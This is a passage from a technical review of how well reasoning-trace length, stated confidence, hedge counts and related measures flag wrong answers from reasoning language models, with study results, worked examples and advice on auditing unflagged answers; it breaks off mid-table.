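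In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on how a model's uncertainty changes over the trace. They computed several kinds of uncertainty at every token and reduced each to five features, such as its slope. On grade-school mathematics, the AUROC reached 0.807, and 0.801 with only the first 300 tokens. Developers could use such an early warning to stop a bad trace before it finishes, although 300 tokens may already cover most of the solution to such an easy problem. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and for the model with the 0.807 result, the AUROC was only 0.519 on a test of formal logic.

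*U-Space* also introduces U-Lens, a measure that reads internal activity without labels. U-Lens starts from lists of words for doubt and certainty and calculates which patterns of activity make the model more likely to produce each kind of word. It then measures how closely the activity at the end of the trace matches the doubt patterns and multiplies the result by predictive entropy. The score needs no extra model calls, but it requires the model's weights and a one-off calculation for each model.

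### Counting hedges against checks

A count of hedging words is nearly the same signal as length, as Althoubi's tests on MATH-500 showed. Pandey and colleagues try to avoid this with the *hedge-to-verify ratio*, which compares expressions of doubt with signs of checking. For a trace with $h$ hedges, such as "maybe" or "not sure", and $v$ checking phrases, such as "let me check", the ratio is

$$\frac{h}{v+1}.$$

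The SelfDoubt ratio is the number of hedges in a reasoning trace divided by one more than the number of checks. With six hedges, the ratio is 2 if there are two checks and 0.5 if there are eleven. A program builds the word lists for each model from 90 unlabelled traces, keeping phrases of up to three words that appear in at least nine of them. The full SelfDoubt score puts the ratio and the model's stated confidence on a common scale and adds them. It requires reasoning that can be read and a changed prompt, but no labelled data or extra model calls.

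Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. About a quarter of the traces contained no hedges, and their answers were right 96% of the time, compared with about 80% for all answers. Flagging every trace that contains a hedge would catch about 95% of errors but would also flag about 70% of correct answers.

They also rechecked the 54 unhedged answers that the answer key marked as wrong, and judged only 8 of them to be real mistakes. Counting only those 8 would cut the unflagged error rate from 3.9% to 0.6%. But faulty keys can also mark wrong answers as right, and the recheck didn't cover those, so 0.6% is probably too low.

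The rule's usefulness varies by model. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's traces had no hedges, and 98% of those answers were right. Only 7 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 775 traces had none, and 3 of those 7 answers were wrong. Short traces are less likely to contain a hedge, so length may explain part of the 96%. The method also depends on style, so training a model to sound more decisive could accidentally disable it.

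The recommended flag is less sensitive. It passes an answer that is unhedged or has an above-average SelfDoubt score, but for models that produce too few unhedged answers, it uses only the score. It leaves 71% of answers unflagged, and 90% of those are right. It therefore catches about 63% of wrong answers and flags about 21% of right ones, almost the same as a length flag with an AUROC of 0.795 would.

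### Length against its rivals

*U-Space* gives the broadest recent comparison. It covers three open reasoning models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1) and 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA, TriviaQA and Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad mathematics problems. Each model answered every question three times, and missing answers are excluded. The middle column gives the AUROC among answers of similar length.

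| Measure | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, similar lengths | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.693 | 0.018 |
| TokUR (five extra passes) | 0.696 | 0.602 | 0.094 |
| Feature-Gaps (fitted to labelled answers) | 0.688 | 0.633 | 0.055 |
| Reasoning and answer length | 0.686 | 0.524 | 0.162 |
| Semantic entropy (ten extra answers) | 0.678 | 0.660 | 0.018 |
| Maximum entropy (the most uncertain token) | 0.677 | 0.627 | 0.050 |
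| Predictive entropy | 0.673 | 0.658 | 0.015 |
| P(True) | 0.567 | 0.556 | 0.011 |

Length does well across all answers for a measure that requires no extra computation. It beats semantic entropy, which added at least 56 seconds per question in a timing test on Gemma 4. Most of the gaps between the top measures are too small to rank them with confidence, and the order changes from model to model. On Gemma 4, TokUR came first with an average AUROC of 0.751. On Magistral, length scored 0.678 and beat the full U-Lens, at 0.657. Length's average AUROC varied less between models than that of any other measure in the table, ranging from 0.677 to 0.701.

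For the middle column, the researchers sorted each model's answers to a benchmark by token count and divided them into ten equal groups. They computed the AUROC within each group and averaged the results. Length's AUROC falls to 0.524 because answers in the same group have nearly the same length, which leaves almost no difference in length to rank them by. The drop is therefore not evidence that length is a poor warning signal.

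The other drops are more informative because they show how much each measure's ranking depended on length. TokUR fell by 0.094, nearly half of its advantage over chance. It sums a quantity over all tokens, so longer traces tend to get higher scores. Maximum entropy has a similar problem, since a longer trace has more chances to contain one very uncertain token. Predictive entropy, which is an average, fell by only 0.015.

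A builder who wants to replace length with another measure should compare the figures for all answers, in the first column, because users receive answers of every length. One who keeps length and adds a second measure should use the figures for answers of similar length, which show what the measure adds to a token count. TokUR looks like the best of the older methods in the first column, but predictive entropy, which needs no extra computation, would probably add more to a length flag.

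Matching by length can also discard part of a real signal, as correcting hedge counts for length can, if uncertainty is what made the model write more. Vashurin and colleagues (2025) proposed another correction in *Uncertainty-LINE*. They fit a straight line that predicts a measure $u$ from length $L$ and keep only the difference:

$$u'=u-(\alpha+\beta L).$$

This method needs no groups, but it assumes that the measure changes with length at a constant rate. Althoubi notes Vashurin and colleagues' own warning that a straight line may not suit multi-step reasoning.

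### Adding filler to the reasoning

Comparing natural traces can't show what happens when only the length changes. *U-Space* therefore includes an experiment with Gemma 4 and 24 easy factual questions, such as the colour of snow. The researchers fixed the answer and filled the reasoning with 0 to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on). At each length they checked that the model would still give the same answer, so nothing relevant to its correctness had changed.

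Measures summed over tokens, including TokUR, rose as the filler grew. Averages such as predictive entropy moved towards the value for counting, which is very predictable text. The internal-activity part of U-Lens changed a little and then levelled off.

Predictive entropy had lost very little in the comparison by length, so the result for averages is a useful warning. Predictable padding can dilute an average and make an uncertain answer look safe. It also makes a false alarm from a length flag more likely. The experiment covers only one model, though. Counting is also much more predictable than ordinary reasoning, so the effect on natural traces is probably smaller.

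### Adding stated confidence to length

Devic and colleagues compared length with verbalized confidence, a measure that *U-Space* leaves out. Averaged over their datasets and prompts, the AUROC of length was within 0.02 to 0.03 of that of verbalized confidence for every model. The two measures overlap only partly, since among OpenThinker2's answers with the same verbalized confidence, those with shorter traces were more often right.

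They therefore added the two measures. Subtracting each measure's average and dividing by its standard deviation puts them on a common scale, and the sign of the length score is reversed so that longer answers score lower. Suppose stated confidence averages 90% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and length averages 6,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 3,000. An answer with 94% confidence and 12,000 tokens scores +0.5 for confidence and −2 for length, a total of −1.5. An answer with 82% confidence and 4,500 tokens scores −1 and +0.5, a total of −0.5. The second answer therefore ranks as safer, although the model stated less confidence in it.

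This calculation needs only a batch of earlier, unlabeled answers to compute the averages and standard deviations. For the four 32-billion-parameter models, the sum beat both of its parts in 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and dataset.

Pandey and colleagues' results are less one-sided. Over their 21 combinations of model and benchmark, the average AUROC was 0.775 for the sum of the two measures, 0.745 for stated confidence alone and 0.696 for length alone. But the sum beat both measures in only 11 of the 21 combinations, and it tended to do worse than the better measure when the other was much weaker. For Qwen3-14B on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning puzzles, stated confidence scored 0.785, length scored only 0.524, and their sum scored 0.723. Equal weights work best when the two measures are about equally good, so it is worth testing each separately before adding them.

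SelfDoubt uses the same kind of sum but replaces length with the hedge-to-verify ratio. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.775 for the length-based sum, but the improvement was not statistically significant. SelfDoubt did better on the four models that returned full traces (0.798 against 0.766) and slightly worse on the three that returned only summaries (0.778 against 0.788).

Althoubi's results seem to contradict the case for combining measures. Althoubi compared the six-signal formula, which includes agreement and was fitted on MATH-500, with agreement alone. On the four other benchmarks, the formula's average AUROC was 0.0003 lower than agreement's, and the formula did worse than agreement on five of the eight models.

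However, Althoubi's comparison starts from a much stronger signal, agreement among eight answers. Adding low-compute signals to agreement seems to bring no improvement on new tasks, but adding stated confidence to length can still improve a flag that uses only one answer. Althoubi's formula also uses weights learned from one mathematics benchmark, which may not suit other subjects, whereas Devic and colleagues learned no weights.

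### Why a good ranking may not improve a vote

Althoubi also tested whether giving more weight to answers with higher confidence could improve majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer is used. Althoubi tried seven weightings, one for each of the six signals and one for the combined formula, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, 5 had a p-value under 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

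Weighting the votes changed the answer in only 1.5% of cases, and the weighted vote was right in 56% of those. Even if the plain vote had been wrong in all of those cases, weighting would have raised overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

AUROC measures how well a signal ranks answers, mostly across different questions, so a signal can score well just by identifying hard questions. That doesn't help in a vote, where all the answers are to the same question. Even a signal that ranks those answers perfectly may not change the vote's result. For example, if five attempts give a wrong answer with 80% confidence each and three give the right answer with 90% each, the wrong answer still wins by 4.0 to 2.7 when votes are weighted by confidence.

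The voting result is therefore weak evidence against a length flag, which only has to indicate which answers to check. The result also doesn't cover choosing a single attempt by its length, as Hassid and colleagues did. It does support Althoubi's broader advice to judge a signal by the decisions it improves. For a flag, that means comparing catch rates on the builder's own questions, at a false alarm rate the builder can tolerate.

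### How reasoning changes stated confidence

Stated confidence is the easiest measure to add to reasoning length, so it matters whether longer reasoning makes stated confidence more trustworthy. Three studies appear to disagree about this.

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) gave 270 questions to a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces. They controlled how long it reasoned, adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop too early. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 with no reasoning and 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning. The highest AUROC was 0.88. On factual questions, AUROC improved even though accuracy did not. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has to explore alternative answers before it can report its uncertainty.

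A second language model that saw only the reasoning identified wrong answers nearly as well as the first model's stated confidence did (AUROCs of 0.841 and 0.851). Podolak and Verma also argue that the model has no hidden sense of its own uncertainty. That doesn't follow, because a model could represent uncertainty internally without stating it. They describe their results as calibration, but AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, and the model still stated about 80% confidence in its wrong answers after more reasoning.

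Mei and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. According to the abstract, reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but on average, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and the ECE rose much more. When a model never learned a fact, more reasoning can raise its stated confidence in a wrong guess without supplying the fact.

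Zeng and colleagues compared long and short reasoning traces on two science benchmarks without changing the effort setting. Accuracy and stated confidence both fell as traces got longer, most clearly for R1. Expected calibration error stayed roughly level up to about 10,000 tokens and then rose modestly for the smaller models.

These findings are compatible because the studies changed different things. At a fixed effort setting, long traces tend to come from hard questions, and the model states less confidence in its answers to them. Raising the effort makes the model reason longer on every question, including those where reasoning doesn't help, and stated confidence can rise. A builder who changes the effort setting should therefore recalibrate stated confidence as well as length.

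The amount of reasoning also affects semantic entropy. Its AUROC was 0.88 when Podolak and Verma computed it from ten short answers written without reasoning. In *U-Space* and *SELFDOUBT*, which used answers from reasoning models, the AUROC was only 0.678 and 0.741. The questions also differed, but we would expect a drop if reasoning makes a model repeat its mistakes. Skipping the reasoning is a poor remedy because only 37% of the short answers were right, compared with 55% when the model used about the same number of tokens for reasoning.

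### Choosing a measure

For a commercial model with hidden reasoning, the practical choices are length, stated confidence and their sum. If the trace is readable, the hedge-to-verify ratio is worth testing against that sum. Agreement is a good choice when answers are short and the stakes are high enough to justify several attempts. A builder who runs an open model can also use predictive entropy and U-Lens, while a probe suits a product with a narrow task and plenty of labels. *U-Space* describes its own measure as "not a calibrated safety detector", and the same caution applies to every measure in the table.

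The first AUROC column comes from *U-Space* and the second from Pandey and colleagues. The two studies used different models and questions, so the figures are comparable only within a column. Neither study tested plain agreement.

| Measure | What the builder needs | Extra model calls | AUROC, three models | AUROC, seven models | Calibration before fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | a token count or the trace | none | 0.686 | 0.696 | none: a count |
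| Stated confidence | a changed prompt | none | – | 0.745 | a percentage, usually too high |
| Length plus stated confidence | both of the above | none | – | 0.775 | none: a relative score |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio plus stated confidence | a readable trace and a changed prompt | none | – | 0.790 | none: a relative score |
| Predictive entropy | token probabilities | none | 0.673 | – | none: an average entropy |
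| U-Lens | the model's weights | none | 0.711 | – | none: a relative score |
| P(True) | the probability of one token | 1 | 0.567 | – | a probability that needs checking |
| TokUR | the model's weights | 5 passes over the text | 0.696 | – | none: a relative score |
| Agreement | repeated answers that are easy to compare | 7 for eight attempts | – | – | a share of attempts, often too high |
| Semantic entropy | repeated answers and a second model | about 10 | 0.678 | 0.741 | none: an entropy |
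| Trained probe | internal activity and several hundred labels | none | 0.75–0.82 on its own task, 0.60–0.69 on others | – | a probability for one task that needs checking |

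## Finding the wrong answers that come with short reasoning

A length flag misses wrong answers with short reasoning, just as every measure that scores a single answer misses some errors. The unflagged error rate shows how common these errors are, but not what kinds they are. A builder who knows the kinds can search for them before release. For example, the model may recall a fact wrongly, misread a question because it resembles a familiar one, accept a false premise, or stop early on a hard problem.

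### Facts recalled wrongly

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models factual questions without letting them look anything up. The table gives results for several of the models on 800 SimpleQA questions, at the lowest reasoning settings. In the remaining cases the model declined to answer.

| Model | Average reasoning length (tokens) | Right | Wrong | Share of attempted answers that were wrong |
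|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 0 | 15.0% | 82.4% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 22.4% | 48.1% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 296 | 22.1% | 40.6% | 65% |
| Qwen3-14B | 469 | 3.4% | 33.1% | 91% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 477 | 41.4% | 14.9% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 534 | 25.9% | 46.3% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 618 | 3.3% | 30.0% | 90% |

(The prompt invited every model except GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to say "I don't know". With that invitation, those two declined more than 80% of the questions.)

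Moëll and colleagues' threshold of 5,000 characters, or roughly 1,250 tokens, is about twice the highest average trace length in the table. Gemini 2.5 Flash averages 192 tokens, so at most 15% of its traces can be that long. Even if all of those traces led to wrong answers, about a third of all the questions would still have received a wrong answer and no flag.

The averages don't show whether wrong answers had shorter traces than right ones. Devic and colleagues found that trace length separated right from wrong answers fairly well on TriviaQA, so a length threshold set on factual questions could catch some of these errors. A threshold set on an exam that requires longer reasoning would miss most of them.

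In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked for the bond amount set in a 2006 criminal case in Florida. With a budget of 256 reasoning tokens, it said it didn't know. With 512, it answered $2 million, and the summary of its reasoning cited news reports that all agreed on the figure, although it had no way to look them up. The correct answer was $3,000. A budget of 512 tokens is about 2,000 characters, so a 5,000-character flag would probably not have appeared.

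Longer reasoning often made this problem worse. When Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, from low to high, its reasoning traces became more than eight times as long and its rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points. Of the new wrong answers, 95% were to questions the model had declined to answer at low effort.

One such question was about the year a computer scientist became a fellow of an AI association. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered a few possible years and declined to answer. At high effort, it answered 2005 after inventing a CV entry and a list on the association's website to support that year. The correct year was 1993. A length flag might catch an error like this, but not if the builder has raised the threshold to suit the longer traces at high effort.

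Zhao and colleagues also explain why reasoning can't supply a missing fact. Suppose a question has $m$ equally likely answers, and let $I$ be the information about the correct one that the model acquired in training. Reasoning only processes what the model already contains, so the chance of failing to give the correct answer is at least

$$1-\frac{I+\ln 2}{\ln m}.$$

With 1,000 possible answers and a model that never learned the fact, $I=0$ and the chance of failure is at least 90%, no matter how long the model reasons. ("I don't know" counts as a failure here.)

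A search tool can supply information the model lacks. On a set of hard research questions, more reasoning cut GPT-5 mini's wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0% when it could search. Without search, more reasoning increased wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

### Misread questions and false premises

A model can also answer the wrong question without making any mistake in its working. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) classified 1,068 failed attempts at mathematical word problems. In 67.1% of them, every equation in the trace was true. The two largest groups, wrong plans carried out correctly and misread questions solved correctly, made up 47.5% of the failures.

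In one test problem from *Detection Is Not Enough*, the model multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, a step the problem didn't call for, and made no further mistakes. The paper doesn't report trace lengths, but this trace contained only four equations, and a length flag would probably miss an error like that. The paper's detector, which examines the reasoning, flagged only 12% of the wrong plans, compared with 18.3% of correct traces.

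Familiar questions may be especially risky. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding by Palod and colleagues (2025) that trace length often reflects how close a problem is to the training data, not how complex it is. If so, a model given a well-known question with one detail changed could produce the short trace that suits the original, along with the original's answer.

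A model can handle the changed detail correctly and still give the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would have been British prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With a budget of 256 tokens (about 1,000 characters), the model correctly moved her birth to 1958 but ran out of tokens before adding ten years. It answered Harold Macmillan, who was prime minister in 1958. With 512 tokens, it gave the right answer, Harold Wilson.

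A question with a false premise may have no correct answer. The first version of *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study that tested reasoning models on puzzles, included such questions. In its River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present. The prompt asked how they should cross, but six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. The study still counted every failure to find a solution as an error.

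Xie and colleagues found that reasoning length is an unreliable warning for questions that lack necessary information. A short trace on such a question can still end in a correct answer, since a model can briefly reply that something is missing.

### Accuracy that rises before it falls

A length flag treats the shortest traces as the safest, but in some of them the model stops reasoning too early. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, had two 1.5-billion-parameter models attempt each question in two mathematics collections ten times. They ranked each question's ten attempts by length and computed the accuracy at each rank.

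In three of the four combinations of model and collection, accuracy rose and then fell as attempts got longer. The most accurate attempt was the second shortest in two of these and the fourth shortest in the other. In the fourth combination, the shortest attempt was the most accurate. The risk from short attempts is therefore limited, and the shortest attempt was right for more than 60% of questions. The 8,000-token cap probably explains part of the drop in accuracy among long attempts, because wrong answers on the harder collection averaged more than 6,000 tokens.

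In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found a similar curve in a much larger model. They ran R1 50 times on each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME and sorted the attempts into five bins by length, relative to the shortest and longest attempts at the same problem. On average, accuracy rose to a peak and then fell as length increased, though the pattern was clearer for some problems than others.

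R1's multiplication results suggest when accuracy rises and then falls as traces get longer. This happened only with numbers of seven to eleven digits. R1 was always right with numbers of up to six digits, whatever the trace length, and almost always wrong with more than twelve. Trace length can't separate right answers from wrong ones when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

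Marjanović and colleagues later repeated the AIME test on a large Qwen3 model and on gpt-oss-120b, and both showed the same rise and fall. The gpt-oss result is more informative because that model's traces are much shorter than R1's and lack R1's repeated self-checks.

The best reasoning length also varies outside mathematics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what people in a story believe. On one benchmark, Qwen3-8B did best when the researchers cut off its reasoning at 1,000 tokens, while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did best with a limit of 2,000. On another benchmark, the larger model did best with a limit of 1,000.

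These curves describe attempts at the same question or a single benchmark. In a mixed set of questions, the shortest traces come mostly from easy questions, which can hide a drop in accuracy at short lengths. A builder should still check for this drop before using isotonic regression, which would smooth it away. Suppose five bins of 100 answers each, ordered from shortest to longest trace, contain 9, 3, 4, 12 and 30 errors. Isotonic regression would merge the first three bins and give them an error rate of 5.3%, although 9% of the answers with the shortest traces in the sample are wrong. If new data confirm the difference, the builder can add a second threshold to flag very short traces too.

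### Stopping early on the hardest problems

*The Illusion of Thinking* gives the best-known evidence that models may reason less when a problem is too hard. Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of $N$ disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^N-1$ moves, so 8 disks need 255.

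The study tested five model configurations, with 25 samples for each puzzle size. As the puzzles got harder, the models used more reasoning tokens while their accuracy fell. Near the point where accuracy reached zero, token use began to fall, even though the models were mostly well below their token limits. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that the puzzles tested the wrong thing. Lawsen pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, and quoted a model that stopped listing Hanoi moves "to avoid making this too long". At about 10 tokens per move, a full solution for 15 disks takes roughly 330,000 tokens, but the Apple study allowed only 64,000. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.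 The trial was too small for precise accuracy figures.

Shojaee and colleagues responded by removing the impossible crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also noted that models usually made their first wrong move long before reaching the output limit, at around move 40 of 255 for 8 disks. This is good evidence against the claim that output limits caused the failures, but it doesn't rule out that a model wrote less because it expected a long answer.

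Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time. It still began to fail at around 8 disks, where it also used fewer tokens per request. But it solved River Crossing puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when a solution existed. When two copies of the model took turns at the Hanoi puzzle, they did worse but kept writing, often moving disks back and forth without finishing. A flag for short reasoning could therefore catch the single model's failures but miss those of the two copies.

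Newer models also use fewer tokens when they fail at harder problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) compared failed attempts at mathematical problems on four levels of difficulty. The average output fell from 101,700 tokens at the lowest level to 73,900 at the highest for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 31,300 to 19,900 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These outputs are still so long that a threshold set on ordinary questions would flag most of them, but a threshold set on the easier problems in the same collection might not.

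On many other tasks, token use doesn't fall at all:

- In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% on the easiest puzzles to 5.7% on the hardest. Across the models tested, average output rose from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens to 20,000–61,000.
- *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared 25 models on a set of reasoning puzzles, leaving out answers that hit the token cap. Wrong answers averaged 1.23 times as many tokens as right ones, and only two models used fewer tokens when they were wrong.
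- *OckBench* (2025) found that token use on rarely solved problems varied widely and was often large.

Stopping early on hard problems therefore causes some wrong answers with short reasoning, but probably not many. A counting task in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) is a better example of what a length flag would miss. On lists too long for the models to count reliably, the median trace was about 2,100 tokens for right answers, 2,700 for wrong numbers, and 6,400 when the model gave no number, usually because it had hit the token cap. A length flag would mostly catch the missing answers, which are easy to detect anyway, and would not reliably separate wrong numbers from right ones.

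### How people interpret a missing warning

Errors that a flag misses do more harm if people take the lack of a warning as a sign that an answer is right. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, studied this with news headlines. In their first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of true and false headlines. Some participants saw warnings on a portion of the false headlines, while a control group saw no warnings. The warnings made people believe the labelled headlines less but the unlabelled ones slightly more.

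The second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. The control group would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. Among people who saw warnings, the figure was 16.1% for false headlines with a warning and 36.2% for those without one.

Labelling a false headline reduced sharing of it by 13.7 percentage points, while sharing of unlabelled false headlines rose by 6.4 points. If those effects stayed constant, warnings would reduce the overall sharing of false headlines only if they covered more than about 32% of them (6.4/(13.7 + 6.4)). The estimated share of wrong answers that a length flag catches on MedMCQA, a little over 40%, would leave little margin above that threshold.

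The 32% figure doesn't carry over directly to AI answers. People sharing headlines have different aims from people looking for an answer, and they may not know whether anyone checked the unlabelled headlines. A length check covers every answer, so the absence of a flag is evidence that an answer is right. In the worked example for R1, the absence of a flag lowers the chance of error from 7% to 2%, which justifies somewhat more trust. But users may trust unflagged answers more than that evidence supports, especially on topics where the flag works badly.

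Experts can make this mistake too. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Twenty readers examined 60 cases with the software's marks, and 19 others examined the same cases without them. Thirty of the cases contained cancer, and the researchers chose them so that the software was wrong on half. For cancers the software had not marked at all, readers who saw its output made the right decision about 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers who didn't.

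This study is closer to the use of a length flag, because the readers were professionals making a medical decision and the software had missed a real problem. But the researchers did not randomly assign readers to the two groups, so differences between the readers could explain part of the gap. The software also failed far more often than it would in normal screening. A mark on an X-ray shows where to look, while a length flag only indicates that something may be wrong. The study is good evidence that a missing warning can make experts less careful, but 25 percentage points is a poor estimate of how much less careful a length flag would make them.

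### Auditing unflagged answers

Before release, the builder should run two tests and keep their results separate. The first estimates how often unflagged answers are wrong by checking a random sample of them from a pilot with real users. The second uses questions written to provoke wrong answers with short reasoning, such as questions about obscure dates, familiar questions with one detail changed, questions with false premises and problems well beyond the model's ability. The second test finds weaknesses faster, but its error rate doesn't indicate how common those errors are in real use.

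Changed questions work best when the builder also runs the originals and compares the answers and trace lengths. If the change alters the correct answer but the model repeats the old one after an equally short trace, the model has probably missed the change.

Graders should check answers against reliable sources, because a language model used as a judge may make the same factual error as the model it is judging. Graders should not see the trace or know whether an answer was flagged. Otherwise they might check unflagged answers less carefully, as the mammography readers seem to have done. Mixing in some flagged answers helps prevent this. Graders should also record "I don't know" separately from right and wrong answers, as Zhao and colleagues advise, because a model can reduce its errors by declining more often.

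For each wrong answer, a specialist then rates how much harm it could do. Suppose a medical product gives 10,000 unflagged answers a month, and the builder grades 200 from each of three topics:

| Topic | Unflagged answers per month | Wrong, out of 200 | Unflagged error rate (95% interval) | Expected wrong answers per month | Serious errors, out of 200 | Expected serious errors per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
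| General advice | 8,000 | 2 | 1% (0.1% to 4%) | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Drug doses | 1,500 | 6 | 3% (1% to 6%) | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Test results | 500 | 14 | 7% (4% to 11%) | 35 | 3 | 8 |

The sample contains 22 errors in 600 answers, or 3.7%, which is higher than the product's unflagged error rate because the sample includes too few answers from the largest topic. Weighting each topic by its number of answers gives 160 errors in 10,000, or 1.6%.

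Drug doses account for about 30 of the 38 expected serious errors, but answers about test results are wrong most often and general advice produces the most errors, so neither the error rate nor the error count identifies the most dangerous topic. The sample of 200 general advice answers contained no serious errors, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 120 serious errors a month, so that topic needs a larger sample.

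The builder should also sort the sampled answers by reasoning length. If the shortest tenth is wrong more often than the next tenth, a second threshold may help. If serious errors about drug doses occur at every length, no threshold will find them, and every answer on that topic needs a check.

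## Wording the warning and deciding what follows it

A length flag is meant to warn users that an answer with long reasoning may be unreliable, but people tend to see long explanations as a good sign. Simply displaying the length, as Moëll and colleagues suggest, could make users trust the riskiest answers more. The warning has to be worded to prevent this, and it has to lead to a check that removes more errors than it adds.

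### Long explanations raise confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 179 people how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Each answer came with a long explanation, a short one, or only a sentence about how confident the model was. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their judgments averaged 0.57 with only the sentence about confidence and 0.54 with long explanations.

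The explanation is separate from the reasoning trace, and a length flag counts only the trace. A model can write 20,000 characters of reasoning and then a two-line answer. The worst case is probably a long trace followed by a long, fluent explanation, because errors are more likely after a long trace and users are less likely to suspect them when the explanation is long and fluent. A builder can ask for shorter explanations without changing the flag's threshold, provided the request doesn't also shorten the reasoning.

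Very short explanations may not be ideal either. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 people judged model answers to critical-thinking questions. They rejected an estimated 54% of wrong answers with medium-length explanations, compared with 25% for short ones and 31% for long ones. But only seven of the answers were wrong, and each appeared at just one length, so differences between the questions could easily explain the result.

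### How people interpret thinking time

Some chatbots display how long the model "thought", and users notice delays even without such a display. The classic finding is that slowness makes a computer look worse. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven experiments that described predictions about things like product sales as quick or slow. In one of them, people rated an algorithm's slow predictions 4.69 out of 7 for accuracy and its quick ones 4.91. For a human colleague, slow predictions scored higher, at 4.85 compared with 3.34 for quick ones.

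Most participants thought prediction was easy for an algorithm and hard for a person. When the researchers described a prediction as difficult, people rated slow predictions as more accurate than quick ones. That finding combines human and algorithmic predictions, and the experiments were too small to establish it for algorithms alone. Still, the finding suggests that people may accept slowness from a reasoning model, since they often ask it hard questions.

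Experiments with chatbots partly support this. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) made 240 people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each answer to begin. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful than those who waited 9 or 20 seconds did (5.76 out of 7, against 6.09 and 6.11). Trust ratings did not differ significantly. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the model was thinking or processing.

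A field study found a much larger effect from how answers appear on screen. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used data from a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The site sometimes replayed a stored answer almost instantly instead of displaying a new one as the model wrote it. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when visitors watched it appear gradually and 29% when it appeared at once, and voters more often called the instant version incorrect. But among answers that appeared gradually, voters did not detectably favor those with longer waits.

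*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that virtual characters seemed less competent and less engaging in spoken conversation when they responded more slowly.

A builder can't predict whether users will take "thought for 40 seconds" as a sign of care, difficulty or a slow server. Few are likely to guess that it means the answer has a higher chance of being wrong.

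### Showing users the reasoning

Another option is to show users the trace itself and let them judge it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants, 25 in each group, had finished high school but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers from R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgments.

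| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
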